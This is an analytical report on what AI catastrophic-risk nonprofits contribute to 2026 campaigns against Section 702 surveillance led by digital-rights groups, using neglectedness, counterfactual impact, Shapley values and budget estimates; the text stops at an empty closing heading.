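# What AI Catastrophic-Risk Groups Add to Surveillance Campaigns Led by Digital-Rights Organizations

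## The two kinds of organization and their usual work

Digital-rights groups have long led the opposition to government surveillance in the United States. These nonprofits defend privacy, free expression and other civil liberties where technology affects them. The best known include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Amnesty International's technology programme, Amnesty Tech. Frontier-risk groups, which are mostly younger, are nonprofits that work mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, such as the risk that one helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control.

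In March 2026, organizations of both kinds signed a letter asking congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) until Congress had stopped agencies from buying Americans' data without a court order. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (2026) lists the signers, including the ACLU, Amnesty International USA, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, as well as three frontier-risk groups: the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

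A frontier-risk group that joins a surveillance campaign already led by others may bring technical knowledge, money, or supporters whom the existing groups could not reach. It may also change nothing. The March letter would still have had 130 signatories without the three frontier-risk groups that signed it.

### Digital-rights groups

Much of these groups' influence comes from court cases. The ACLU and EFF represent people in lawsuits against the government and file amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. ACLU lawyers represented the defendant in *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer's phone has been.

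Other groups specialize in finding out what governments do. EPIC requests official records and sues when agencies refuse to release them. Amnesty Tech runs a laboratory that examines the phones of journalists and activists for traces of commercial spyware. EFF works more broadly. It builds privacy software, investigates surveillance technology at the US-Mexico border, supports a ban on government use of face recognition, and opposes automated monitoring of people's political views on social media.

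AI catastrophic-risk groups have mostly met digital-rights organizations through lobbying. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes policy analysis for lawmakers, while Demand Progress gathers petition signatures and assembles coalitions. Demand Progress convened the March 2026 letter with the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Such campaigns involve much repetition. In December 2025, privacy advocates sent the House Judiciary Committee four reforms they wanted in any extension of Section 702, listed in the Brennan Center's *FISA 702 Reform Priorities Coalition Letter* (2025). By November 2026, advocates were concerned that Congress would quietly renew Section 702 inside the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter against that plan from Demand Progress and 26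 other groups. Eight days later, EFF's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) made the same case. Any group that joined in March 2026 was working with organizations that had already drafted their demands and knew which committees to send them to.

Digital-rights groups also lobby city councils, often with model bills that volunteers can take to their own representatives. One such effort suggests that the two kinds of organization had contact before 2026. In an interview with EFF, a member of a local chapter of Encode Justice, the youth organization that became Encode AI, described lobbying the council of Cary, North Carolina, to pass an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. The chapter had first won the support of several civil-liberties and security groups.

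### Frontier-risk groups

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and is the broadest of the frontier-risk groups. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and its *Our mission* page lists advanced AI, military AI and nuclear war among its current concerns. It lobbies, educates policymakers and the public, convenes meetings, and funds outside research. The grants matter here because few advocacy groups can both sign letters with their allies and fund them.

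Encode AI is one of the organizations it funds, so two of the three frontier-risk signatures on the March letter come from a grantmaker and its grantee. Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15. Introducing an interview with her, Qureshi writes that it has since grown from a youth organization into the leader of a coalition that includes family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode calls itself a small advocacy team, and most of its record is in legislation. It sponsored SB 53, a California law that makes frontier AI companies disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers, and it helped pass related laws in New York and Illinois. It also secured a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the defense bill for fiscal year 2025, which is useful experience for a surveillance campaign that runs through the same bill. Encode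 lists the erosion of individual liberty among the harms it wants to prevent, along with bioweapons, harm to children and loss of human control.

The Alliance for Secure AI started in Washington in 2025. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, organized for the conservative Tea Party movement and later ran Republican congressional campaigns. According to the Washington Examiner's *Brendan Steinhauser*, the Alliance aims to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI. It works largely through advertising and the press, with different messages for different political audiences. The Alliance was already addressing surveillance before the March letter. In July 2025, its communications director wrote a newspaper column criticizing the data-analysis company Palantir and warning that AI could be used against US citizens.

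The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, is mainly a research organization. It describes its work as safety research, training new researchers and advocating for safety standards. It is best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which more than 700 researchers and public figures signed. None of the recent papers it lists appears to be about government surveillance. Its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says it defends American leadership in AI against national security threats, which may make it a less natural partner for a campaign to restrict intelligence agencies. Neither the Center nor the fund signed the March letter.

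Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is harder to classify. Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023 to work on AI policy generally. ARI's *Our Priorities* includes standard frontier-risk proposals, such as testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it also covers election deepfakes, job losses, creators' rights over training data, and faster permits for data centers. Catastrophic risk is one heading among several, so ARI falls outside the definition on a strict reading. The classification matters because ARI published detailed analysis of Section 702 in 2026, and whether it counts as a frontier-risk group determines whether these groups are credited with that expertise. Government surveillance is not among ARI's listed priorities, so for ARI too, the Section 702 analysis was an addition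 to its usual work.

AI companies are easier to exclude, even when their leaders talk about catastrophic risk. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly refused a Pentagon demand to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance. But in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also stressed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that it supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A company in that position is a supplier negotiating with a customer. Its refusal may do more for privacy than many letters, but it is little evidence of what nonprofits contribute.

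### What surveillance policy covers

Surveillance policy spans several bodies of law that Congress, the courts and city councils handle separately. These cover intelligence collection, including Section 702; agencies' purchases of personal data; police technology such as face recognition and license-plate readers; and the military's use of AI to analyze information about people. In Senate testimony, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described Section 702 as one of many overlapping powers. Goitein (2026) warned that gaps in the others increasingly give the government access to Americans' sensitive information without a warrant. Closing one route may therefore achieve less than it seems to if officials can get similar information by another.

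Two reforms dominate the campaigns of 2026. The first is a **warrant requirement**, which would make officials get a judge's approval before searching collected data for an American's communications. Section 702 permits the targeting only of foreigners abroad, but when one of them exchanges emails with someone in Ohio, the Ohioan's messages enter the database too. FBI staff can then search for the Ohioan by name without going to a judge, which critics call the backdoor search loophole. PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* reported that the FBI ran a single batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The surveillance court found a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", according to its opinion as quoted in EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). If each search for an American needed its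 own warrant, the FBI would have had to justify its interest in each donor separately, making a batch search of that kind impractical.

Opponents of requiring a warrant say it would slow urgent investigations. Allie Maloney, a policy analyst, replies in *Security Without a Blank Check* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) that officials with good reason to suspect an American could usually satisfy a judge, and that the leading reform bill makes exceptions for emergencies. Whether the Constitution already requires a warrant is unsettled. A federal district court held in 2025 that it does, reasoning from the rule that police who have lawfully seized a phone still need a warrant to search it. The court that supervises FISA surveillance has taken a different view.

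The other reform would close the **data broker loophole**, which lets the government buy personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* traces the loophole to a 1986 law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. That law restricts what phone and email providers may disclose to the government, but leaves them freer to disclose data to private companies and does not cover many of the apps that now record where people go. Data brokers buy such information and can resell it to government agencies.

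The FBI is one such customer. On March 18, 2026, the day before the coalition letter, its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercially available data and has gained valuable intelligence from it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the purchases include location data from online advertising, and that Patel's answer reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. The FBI would have needed a warrant under *Carpenter* to compel a phone company to produce its location records, but it could buy location data from a broker without one. Senator Ron Wyden called the purchases a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them.

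Congress could adopt either reform without the other. The March letter made renewal conditional only on fixing the purchase of data, and Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) acknowledges that this fix means amending laws beyond FISA. By June, a bipartisan coalition was pressing for both reforms in EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026).

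### Why AI connects the two fields

Advances in AI affect surveillance even if agencies collect no new data. A record of one phone's movements, a browsing history and a few sightings of a license plate may each reveal little, but together they can show where someone lives, works, worships and sees a doctor. An investigator with enough time could always combine such records for one suspect. Doing it for everyone would have taken more investigators than any agency employs, and that shortage protected people even where the law did not. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argues that AI removes this limit. Amodei similarly argues that AI can assemble scattered purchased data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale.

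Frontier-risk groups also worry about who ends up holding power. The Future of Life Institute opposes AI that endangers humanity "via power concentration" as well as by other routes, and cheap surveillance could plausibly concentrate power. A government that needs thousands of people to watch its opponents depends on those people's cooperation. If software does most of the watching, a small group at the top needs far fewer people to cooperate.

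*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, collects examples of AI strengthening executives at the expense of basic rights. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combined cameras, Wi-Fi data and police checkpoints in one platform that flagged people as risky before they had done anything. Other examples come from democracies. In the Netherlands, according to the paper, members of parliament learned only from leaks about a secret system that scored people for welfare fraud. These cases establish that such uses exist, but they do not measure how much AI adds to a government's power. Barez and colleagues decline to say whether the technology is a central cause of the wider turn toward authoritarianism.

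Digital-rights groups already knew that AI makes surveillance cheaper. EFF says so in its policy statements, and Demand Progress put artificial intelligence first in the title of the March letter. They also partly share the concern about power. Scott, who directs EPIC's surveillance oversight program, calls AI analysis of mass data an existential threat to American democracy. Any expertise that frontier-risk groups add probably has to be more specific than the general warning, such as knowledge of what current models can infer from a given set of records, or of which contract terms and technical limits would restrain their use.

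## How to tell added impact from duplicated work

Whether a frontier-risk group adds anything by signing a letter, paying for a study or lobbying a senator depends on what would have happened without it and on what else it could have done with the same staff and money. Most methods for estimating this come from economics and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labor do the most good. These methods require numbers that nobody has for a lobbying campaign, but invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning.

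### Neglectedness

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. People use it as a quick guide to what extra resources would achieve, on the theory that earlier arrivals have already taken the best opportunities. The usual formula comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

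- Scale = good done ÷ percent of the problem solved
- Solvability = percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that a niche receives $5 million a year, that an equally important field receives $100 million, and that doubling the money would solve 10 percent of either problem. Assume also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling achieves the same amount however large the field already is. The good done by an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's existing funding, and the first extra dollar does twenty times as much good in the niche as in the larger field. An extra $1 million raises spending by 20 percent in the niche and solves 2.6 percent of its problem. In the larger field, it raises spending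 by 1 percent and solves 0.14 percent of the problem. The whole million therefore does about eighteen times as much good in the niche, slightly less than the first dollar's twenty, because returns fall as the niche's funding grows.

80,000 Hours' scoring system adds two points for every tenfold difference, so a factor of twenty puts the niche 2.6 points ahead. The organization regards a comparison as a close call when two problems' total scores differ by three points or less, so it would not treat this lead as decisive.

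Owen Cotton-Barratt made the argument for logarithmic returns in an essay for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns areas that contain many separate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Suppose about as many problems need 10 to 100 hours of work as need 100 to 1,000, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, each later batch will take about ten times as much work as the one before for the same benefit.

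Returns still diminish roughly logarithmically when people cannot tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modeled 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and assumed that people without this knowledge would work on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of work, an extra unit achieved about a quarter of what it had achieved after 200 units, compared with the fifth that a strict logarithmic rule predicts.

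Surveillance policy only partly fits this description. City ordinances, records requests, lawsuits and federal bills are separate problems of very different difficulty. But Cotton-Barratt excludes areas where one success would be far larger than the next, and a warrant requirement for Section 702 might matter far more than most other reforms. The rule can also fail when a field is just starting or nearly finished.

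The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the field. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that someone with a motive could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. Many established organizations work on government surveillance, while perhaps a handful of people specialize in what AI can extract from purchased location data. A frontier-risk group could place the same project in either field, but it has to use the same definition to assess both scale and neglectedness. Counting all the benefits of ending mass surveillance but only the budgets of the location-data specialists would make almost any project look highly cost-effective.

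### Where neglectedness misleads

Legislation is an obvious exception to diminishing returns. Feng's essay on the limits of neglectedness lists passing laws among the projects that need a large investment before they produce any benefit. Returns can also rise because people get better at the work, or because each adoption makes the next more valuable. Feng argues that progress in most real fields follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat. If so, an additional dollar may have the most effect in a field that already has a lot of money.

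A vote in Congress is an extreme case because, when all 435 members vote, a House amendment passes with 218 votes and fails with 217. The value of persuading one more member therefore depends on the chance that the vote will be that close. If advocates expect a near tie, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten votes, one extra vote has about a 4 percent chance of deciding the outcome. If they expect to lose by thirty votes, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent, roughly a ninetieth as high. Even if crowding made each vote twenty times as expensive to win, the close fight would still be the better use of money. Surveillance votes can be this close, as in 2024, when the House tied on a warrant requirement.

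Neglect can also be a disadvantage for a cause, because a newcomer has to build up basic knowledge from nothing. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes reaching this view after first counting it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on baitfish or on rodents fed to pet snakes. A newcomer to surveillance policy avoids most of this groundwork because digital-rights groups have already done it.

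Crowding hardly matters for some tasks. To adapt an example from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, paying people to haul trash out of a yard costs about the same per load from the first to the last. Requests for police records may be similar, since even the hundredth department has its own contracts and files. Some gaps also exist for good reason, since others may have tried the obvious approach and found that it failed. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglectedness is a useful sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons.

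In a 2025 post, tlevin came close to saying that people should drop the concept of neglectedness altogether. The post, part of the running forum series *tlevin's Quick takes* (tlevin, 2023), called the concept a disaster for effective altruism, with deliberate exaggeration. tlevin objected that people kept rejecting projects as "not neglected" without checking whether they could improve on what others were doing. US politics is crowded, yet newcomers from effective altruism found room there for better polling and message-testing.

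Karthik Tadepalli replied to tlevin that every neglected field is part of some larger field that is not neglected, so good grants inside a crowded field prove little. He sees neglectedness as useful mainly for keeping donors from paying for work that others would have funded anyway. David Moss suggested in another reply that broad rules of thumb are for comparing whole causes in the abstract, and that people need them less once they can assess a specific project.

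Moss's position suits the surveillance campaigns of 2026 because they are specific enough to examine one at a time. A frontier-risk group may be able to use neglectedness to decide where to look for work, but not to determine whether a particular brief or letter was needed. It also helps to ask which resource is scarce, since Feng points out that a well-funded field may still lack particular skills. If a campaign has fifty lawyers but nobody who can test what a language model infers from location records, a researcher who can do so is likely to add much more than another lawyer.

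### Counterfactual impact

An organization's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with its work and what would have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as a subtraction:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the organization − value of the world without it

If the organization had not existed, other groups would have noticed the gap, and one of them might have filled it.

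A frontier-risk group might file an amicus brief explaining how AI can identify people from supposedly anonymous data. If a digital-rights group would otherwise have filed an equally good brief by the same deadline, the frontier-risk group's brief duplicates that work and has no counterfactual impact. Often, though, the digital-rights group's brief would have been late or worse.

When a newcomer helps a reform pass sooner, one can sometimes estimate the value of the time gained. Suppose a reform worth 12 units a year would have passed in December anyway, but passes in April because of the newcomer. The newcomer's contribution is eight months of the reform, or 8 units, rather than the reform's whole lifetime value. A short delay does more harm when a law is about to expire, because a reform that misses one renewal may have to wait years for the next.

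The impact of a difference in quality is harder to measure. Lawyers working alone might have filed a brief with the same legal argument but a vaguer account of the technology. In that case, the technical group gets credit for the improvement only to the extent that it influenced the judges. If they would have ruled the same way on the weaker brief, the better one did not affect the ruling, though lawyers may still use it in the next case.

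A newcomer can also replace an established group on one task and still add something, because the established group is free to do other work. In Sempere's example from charity, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Without that spending, the British government's aid department would have put $500,000 into the same nets. Instead, the department spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus $250,000 for the good that the displaced money does elsewhere, which comes to the equivalent of $750,000 of nets.

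If a frontier-risk group drafts a technical comment that an EFF analyst would otherwise have written, its added impact is whatever the analyst does with the week saved. That may be a great deal if the analyst turns to a subject nobody else covers. The group's impact may also be negative, because a newcomer with money can draw an established organization into a joint project and away from better work it had planned.

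Nobody can observe what would have happened without the organization, so any estimate of its impact has to be probabilistic. If there was an 80 percent chance that someone else would have filed an equally good brief, the organization's expected contribution is 20 percent of the brief's value. Backups look less useful in hindsight than they were. Manheim illustrates this with COVID-19 vaccines in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Once three Western vaccines had succeeded, each seemed dispensable because the other two existed. But if each team had begun with an independent 50 percent chance of success, any given team had a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed, which could justify the investment when a vaccine was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It may likewise be sensible for two groups to lobby the same undecided senator, even if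 one turns out to have been enough.

### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

Work that changes the outcome can still be a mistake. The staff, money and political attention that go into it have other uses, and the value of the best of these is the opportunity cost. Net impact subtracts it:

net impact = counterfactual impact − opportunity cost

If three months of lobbying for a warrant requirement add 30 units of good, and the same lobbyist would have added 40 by working on a frontier AI bill, the net impact is −10. Both estimates need to be checked for duplicated work. If another group would have done the lobbyist's work on the AI bill anyway, the lobbyist would have added much less than 40 there.

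Signing a letter takes perhaps an hour of staff time, so even a tiny effect can justify it. The political attention a group uses up may matter more than the staff time. A group that asks a senator's office for help on Section 702 may find the same office less willing to hear about AI safety testing the following month. But the first meeting may also make it easier to get a second.

When two organizations divide work between them, the relevant comparison is not which is better at a task but which gives up less by doing it. Suppose that a month of one employee's time produces the following units of result:

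| | Surveillance law | Frontier AI policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digital-rights group | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier-risk group | 12 | 24 |

The frontier-risk group is better at both tasks, but it gives up two units of frontier AI policy for every unit of surveillance reform it produces. The digital-rights group gives up only half a unit, so it has the comparative advantage in surveillance reform.

Suppose each group has ten staff-months and splits them equally between surveillance reform and frontier AI policy. Together they produce 110 units of surveillance reform and 145 of AI policy. If the digital-rights group instead spends all its time on surveillance, and the frontier-risk group spends one month on surveillance and nine on AI policy, the totals become 112 and 216. Both causes do better, so the frontier-risk group should move away from surveillance whichever cause one cares about more.

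How far the frontier-risk group should move toward surveillance work depends on the relative value of the two results. As long as a unit of surveillance reform is worth more than half a unit of frontier AI policy and less than two, it is best for each group to do only its own specialty. The frontier-risk group should switch to surveillance only if a unit of reform there is worth more than two units of AI policy. A group that sees mass surveillance as a route to a permanent concentration of power might well value it that highly. 80,000 Hours recommends this approach for any large group of people with shared aims, asking first how the whole group should divide itself among the problems and then where each member's comparative advantage lies.

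The rule assumes that a group can move its resources to other work, but often it cannot. A donor may have given money only for privacy work. A researcher who studies whether models can identify anonymous writers may have no talent for drafting AI legislation. In such cases the group could not have produced the 24 in the table with that money or that person, so the opportunity cost may be close to zero.

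The rule also fails when a task needs both groups. A technical brief may require both a litigator who knows the court and a researcher who can run the experiments. If a month from each yields a joint brief worth 60, that beats the 34 they would produce by working apart on their own specialties. The value of a specialist's time also varies. Two days spent checking the technical definitions in a surveillance bill may prevent a serious loophole, while a tenth week on the same bill may add very little. Brief, specific help can therefore be worthwhile even for a group that should not run a surveillance program.

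### Sharing credit for a joint win

Suppose a court victory worth 100 needs a lead organization to run the case and one technical expert to explain the technology. Two equally good experts, A and B, take part. Without B, A would have been enough, so B's counterfactual impact is 0. A's is also 0 for the same reason, although the case would have failed if neither had taken part. The lead organization's counterfactual impact is 100.

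The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley developed in game theory, is a way to divide credit for a joint result. One imagines the participants joining in every possible order and averages what each adds on arrival. With n participants there are n! orders, so the formula is:

Shapley value = (value the participant adds on joining, summed over all n! orders) ÷ n!

Three participants can join in six orders. In each, the whole 100 goes to whoever completes the necessary pair.

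| Order of joining | Who completes the pair |
|---|---|
| Lead, A, B | A |
| Lead, B, A | B |
| A, Lead, B | Lead |
| B, Lead, A | Lead |
| A, B, Lead | Lead |
| B, A, Lead | Lead |

The lead organization completes the pair in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 66.7. Each expert completes it in one order and has a value of 16.7. Sempere reaches the same figures for an employer with one vacancy and two qualified applicants.

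If Expert A is removed, Expert B becomes indispensable, and B's counterfactual impact rises from 0 to 100 even though B does the same work as before. B's Shapley value rises less, from 16.7 to 50. With three experts instead of two, each expert would get 8.3 and the lead organization would get 75. Under the Shapley value, a person's credit for supplying something shrinks as more people can supply it, but it never reaches zero.

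By contrast, work that makes no difference under any circumstances gets no credit on either measure. An example is the 133rd signature on a letter, if it would not have changed the outcome regardless of the order in which the signers joined.

According to *Shapley values an introductory example*, the most important advantage of Shapley values is that the shares add up to the total, which helps avoid double counting. Counterfactual impacts don't always add up to the total. If four organizations are each indispensable to a win worth 100, each can truthfully report a counterfactual impact of 100. A donor who adds up the four reports would count the same win four times and get 400.

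The Shapley value has its own weakness, because it depends on how one counts the participants. Suppose we count the lead organization as two, one that runs the lawsuit and another that collects the evidence, and that both are necessary. Each expert's share falls from 16.7 to 8.3, though nothing about the case has changed. Sempere noticed the same effect in an imaginary vaccination program, where counting the government as ten agencies cut a charity's share from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. A coalition letter could be counted as the work of one organizer or of more than a hundred participants, so precise Shapley values for such campaigns would mean very little.

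### Which measure should guide decisions

Sempere's original essay recommends using the Shapley value to choose projects as well as to share credit. In one of its examples, taken from an earlier online discussion, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. Funding Q or R would give each of them only 10. Two donors who pursue counterfactual impact may therefore settle on P, although funding Q and R would produce 20 units in total. Under the Shapley value, each donor would get 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, which favors funding Q and R.

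If Bob has already given his money to P, however, Alice can create 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she counts only half of P's value as hers, she will choose Q and create 5 fewer units. In a reply that Manheim quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord said that Shapley values apply when other people's decisions are still "live". Once Bob has paid, Alice should treat his payment as fixed and ask what her own money will change. She can still use the Shapley value to do this, because she is now the only person with a decision to make. As Sempere notes, the Shapley and counterfactual values are equal when there is only one agent.

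The older and simpler approach divides the total by the number of people who helped, so ten people who together save ten lives get credit for one life each. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* attacks this "share of the total" view and argues that anyone choosing between two actions should compare what would happen under each. The philosopher Derek Parfit had rejected the view decades earlier, and some of the objections also apply to careless uses of the Shapley value. Suppose $5,000 could save three lives through a project that another donor will almost certainly fund anyway, or one life through a project with no other donor. Two interchangeable donors would share the credit for the first project, getting 1.5 lives each, which looks better than the one life from the second. But giving to the first project would change almost nothing, while giving to the second would save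 someone who would otherwise die.

If a well-staffed surveillance campaign will go just as well without a frontier-risk group, neither the campaign's value nor a share of the credit is a reason for the group to accept an invitation to join. This holds even if the campaign is worth far more than anything the group could do alone.

In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) addresses Parfit's objections and concedes that no method of dividing credit is fully satisfactory. He outlines an impossibility theorem to show this, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. People therefore have to choose which defects to accept.

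Manheim worries about what happens when everyone reasons counterfactually at once. Large funders respond to one another year after year, so very few of their decisions are final. If each waits to see whether another will pay, they end up trying to shift costs onto one another instead of cooperating. Manheim sees this in the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that tries to estimate how much less other health funders give because of its grants. Advocacy groups could have the same problem. If three organizations could each supply a court with a technical brief and each assumes that another will, the court may receive none.

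A counterexample in the replies under Manheim's essay suggests that groups should not always maximize their Shapley values. Three groups can each attempt a project at a cost of 2. Each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and one or more successes are worth 8 in total. The expected gain is 4 − 2 = 2 with one attempt, 6 − 4 = 2 with two, and 7 − 6 = 1 with three. With three groups, each has a Shapley value of one-third, so if groups join whenever their share is positive, all three will join and waste half the possible gain. Vasco Grilo, who calculated the correct Shapley value, pointed out that a positive share only makes joining better than doing nothing, and that real groups have other options. A simpler remedy is for the three groups to talk and agree on who will make the attempt. Manheim, who had called the Shapley value indisputably correct for such cases, conceded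 in the discussion that it is sometimes the wrong tool.

Knowing which groups have already committed to the work settles most of this dispute. A frontier-risk group considering a campaign that others have already planned and staffed should look at its counterfactual impact, because the others will go ahead regardless. Groups that are still choosing their tasks will gain more from talking to each other than from any formula. The Shapley value is most useful to a donor evaluating past work. In the court case with two experts, a donor who relied on counterfactual impact alone would credit each expert with zero impact and might stop funding both, leaving the next case with no expert.

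### Questions for each campaign

Evidence from a real campaign will rarely support numbers this exact, but answering five questions can still distinguish a likely contribution from likely duplication.

1. Who was already leading the work? Dates help here. If a digital-rights group published the same demand months before a frontier-risk group endorsed it, the newcomer did not originate the demand, though it may have helped in some other way.

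2. What was missing? A campaign may have plenty of legal skill and lack money, technical evidence, or access to lawmakers of one party. The best evidence is a gap that people in the campaign had identified before the newcomer arrived, since almost anything can look like a missing piece afterward.

3. What did the newcomer supply? A new experiment, a draft amendment or a meeting with an undecided lawmaker is easier to trace than "support". A signature counts as something supplied, but its effect depends on whether the name meant anything to the people who received the letter.

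4. Would someone else have supplied it, as well and as soon? Other groups' staff, past work and announced plans all bear on this. A task that three organizations do routinely would probably have found someone. One that needs a rare skill might not have. Where another group would have stepped in, it matters what that group did with the time it saved.

5. What did the newcomer give up? For a signature, almost nothing. For a year of a policy team's time, the answer may be an AI safety bill that nobody else was ready to write.

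## Money and staff: whether surveillance policy is neglected

The largest digital-rights groups publish their total income. Their spending on surveillance policy is much harder to find, because they report spending by type of work, such as litigation or public education, and seldom by subject. Whether the field looks neglected therefore depends heavily on how that spending is estimated.

### What the groups raise and spend

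The ACLU is far larger than the other digital-rights groups. The national organization took in $554.6 million and spent $481.8 million in the year to March 2025, according to ACLU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It spent $44.9 million on fundraising alone, well above the $25.8 million that EFF spent in total in the year to June 2025, according to the summary of EFF's tax filing in 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*. EPIC is smaller still. It spent $2.4 million on programs in tax year 2023, according to EPIC's *Form 990* (2024). A single state branch of the ACLU can outspend EPIC, as ACLU of Massachusetts' *Financial Summary* (2026) shows.

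| Organization | Period | Revenue | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACLU, national | Year to March 2025 | $554.6M | $481.8M | 695 |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | Fiscal 2025 | $13.5M | $9.1M | – |
| EFF | Year to June 2025 | $21.6M | $25.8M | 121 |
| EPIC | 2023 | – | $2.4M (programs only) | – |

These figures cover everything each organization does. The field is larger, since the Center for Democracy and Technology, Demand Progress and Amnesty Tech have their own budgets.

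The ACLU's accounts are easy to misread in several ways when adding up the field's funding. The national organization consists of two legal entities, one mainly for lobbying and one mainly for litigation and public education. Revenue was $222.1 million in ACLU's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) and $306.8 million in ACLU Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). Their sum is about $26 million less than the annual report's total, mainly because the report also includes $42.7 million of donated legal work from outside lawyers. That work is valuable, but the ACLU cannot use it to hire a lobbyist or a data scientist.

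The state affiliates employ another 1,480 people, and the national accounts leave out their finances. But the national organization spent $196 million, about two-fifths of its budget, on supporting affiliates, so adding their budgets to the national figure would count much of that money twice.

### How much goes to surveillance

The ACLU's annual report has chapters on free speech, immigrants' rights, LGBTQ equality, voting, reproductive freedom and disability, but none on surveillance. Forty percent of its legal actions against the Trump administration over the past year concerned immigrants' rights. Its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project handles most surveillance cases. The project's deputy director, Nathan Freed Wessler, argued *Carpenter* in the Supreme Court and, according to the ACLU, focuses on surveillance and privacy. But the project also handles free speech, and the ACLU's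 $21.5 million for legislative advocacy covers all the subjects it lobbies on.

Surveillance probably takes a much larger share of the budget at EFF. Most of the court cases highlighted in EFF's *2025 Annual Report* involve surveillance or the government's handling of personal data, including a challenge to San Jose's license-plate readers. EFF also maintains the Atlas of Surveillance, a database with more than 15,000 entries on police technology. But its budget also pays for work on copyright, the right to repair devices, and free software that helps websites encrypt their traffic.

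EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists four program areas: surveillance oversight, AI and human rights, consumer protection, and the governance of online platforms. These overlap, since a complaint about a data broker may both protect consumers and stop the broker from supplying data to the government.

The rough estimate below therefore uses guesses for the shares, with deliberately wide ranges. The base figures for all three organizations exclude fundraising and management, and the ACLU's also excludes affiliate support.

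| | Program spending | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACLU, national | $211.5M | 2% = $4.2M | 10% = $21.1M |
| EFF | $18.3M | 30% = $5.5M | 70% = $12.8M |
| EPIC | $2.4M | 25% = $0.6M | 50% = $1.2M |
| Total | $232.2M | about $10M | about $35M |

The three organizations' combined budgets come to about $510 million, roughly 15 to 50 times these estimates of surveillance spending. If returns are logarithmic, treating the combined budgets as surveillance spending would underrate the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, this mistake would lower the neglectedness score by 2.3 to 3.4 points, which could by itself reverse a conclusion about whether surveillance policy is neglected.

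An extra $1 million would raise the three groups' surveillance spending by about 3 percent on the high guess of what they spend now and 10 percent on the low one. Other national groups and the ACLU's affiliates also work on surveillance, so the percentage increase for the whole field would be smaller. Even so, a single medium-sized grant would be noticeable.

### Comparing advocates with the government

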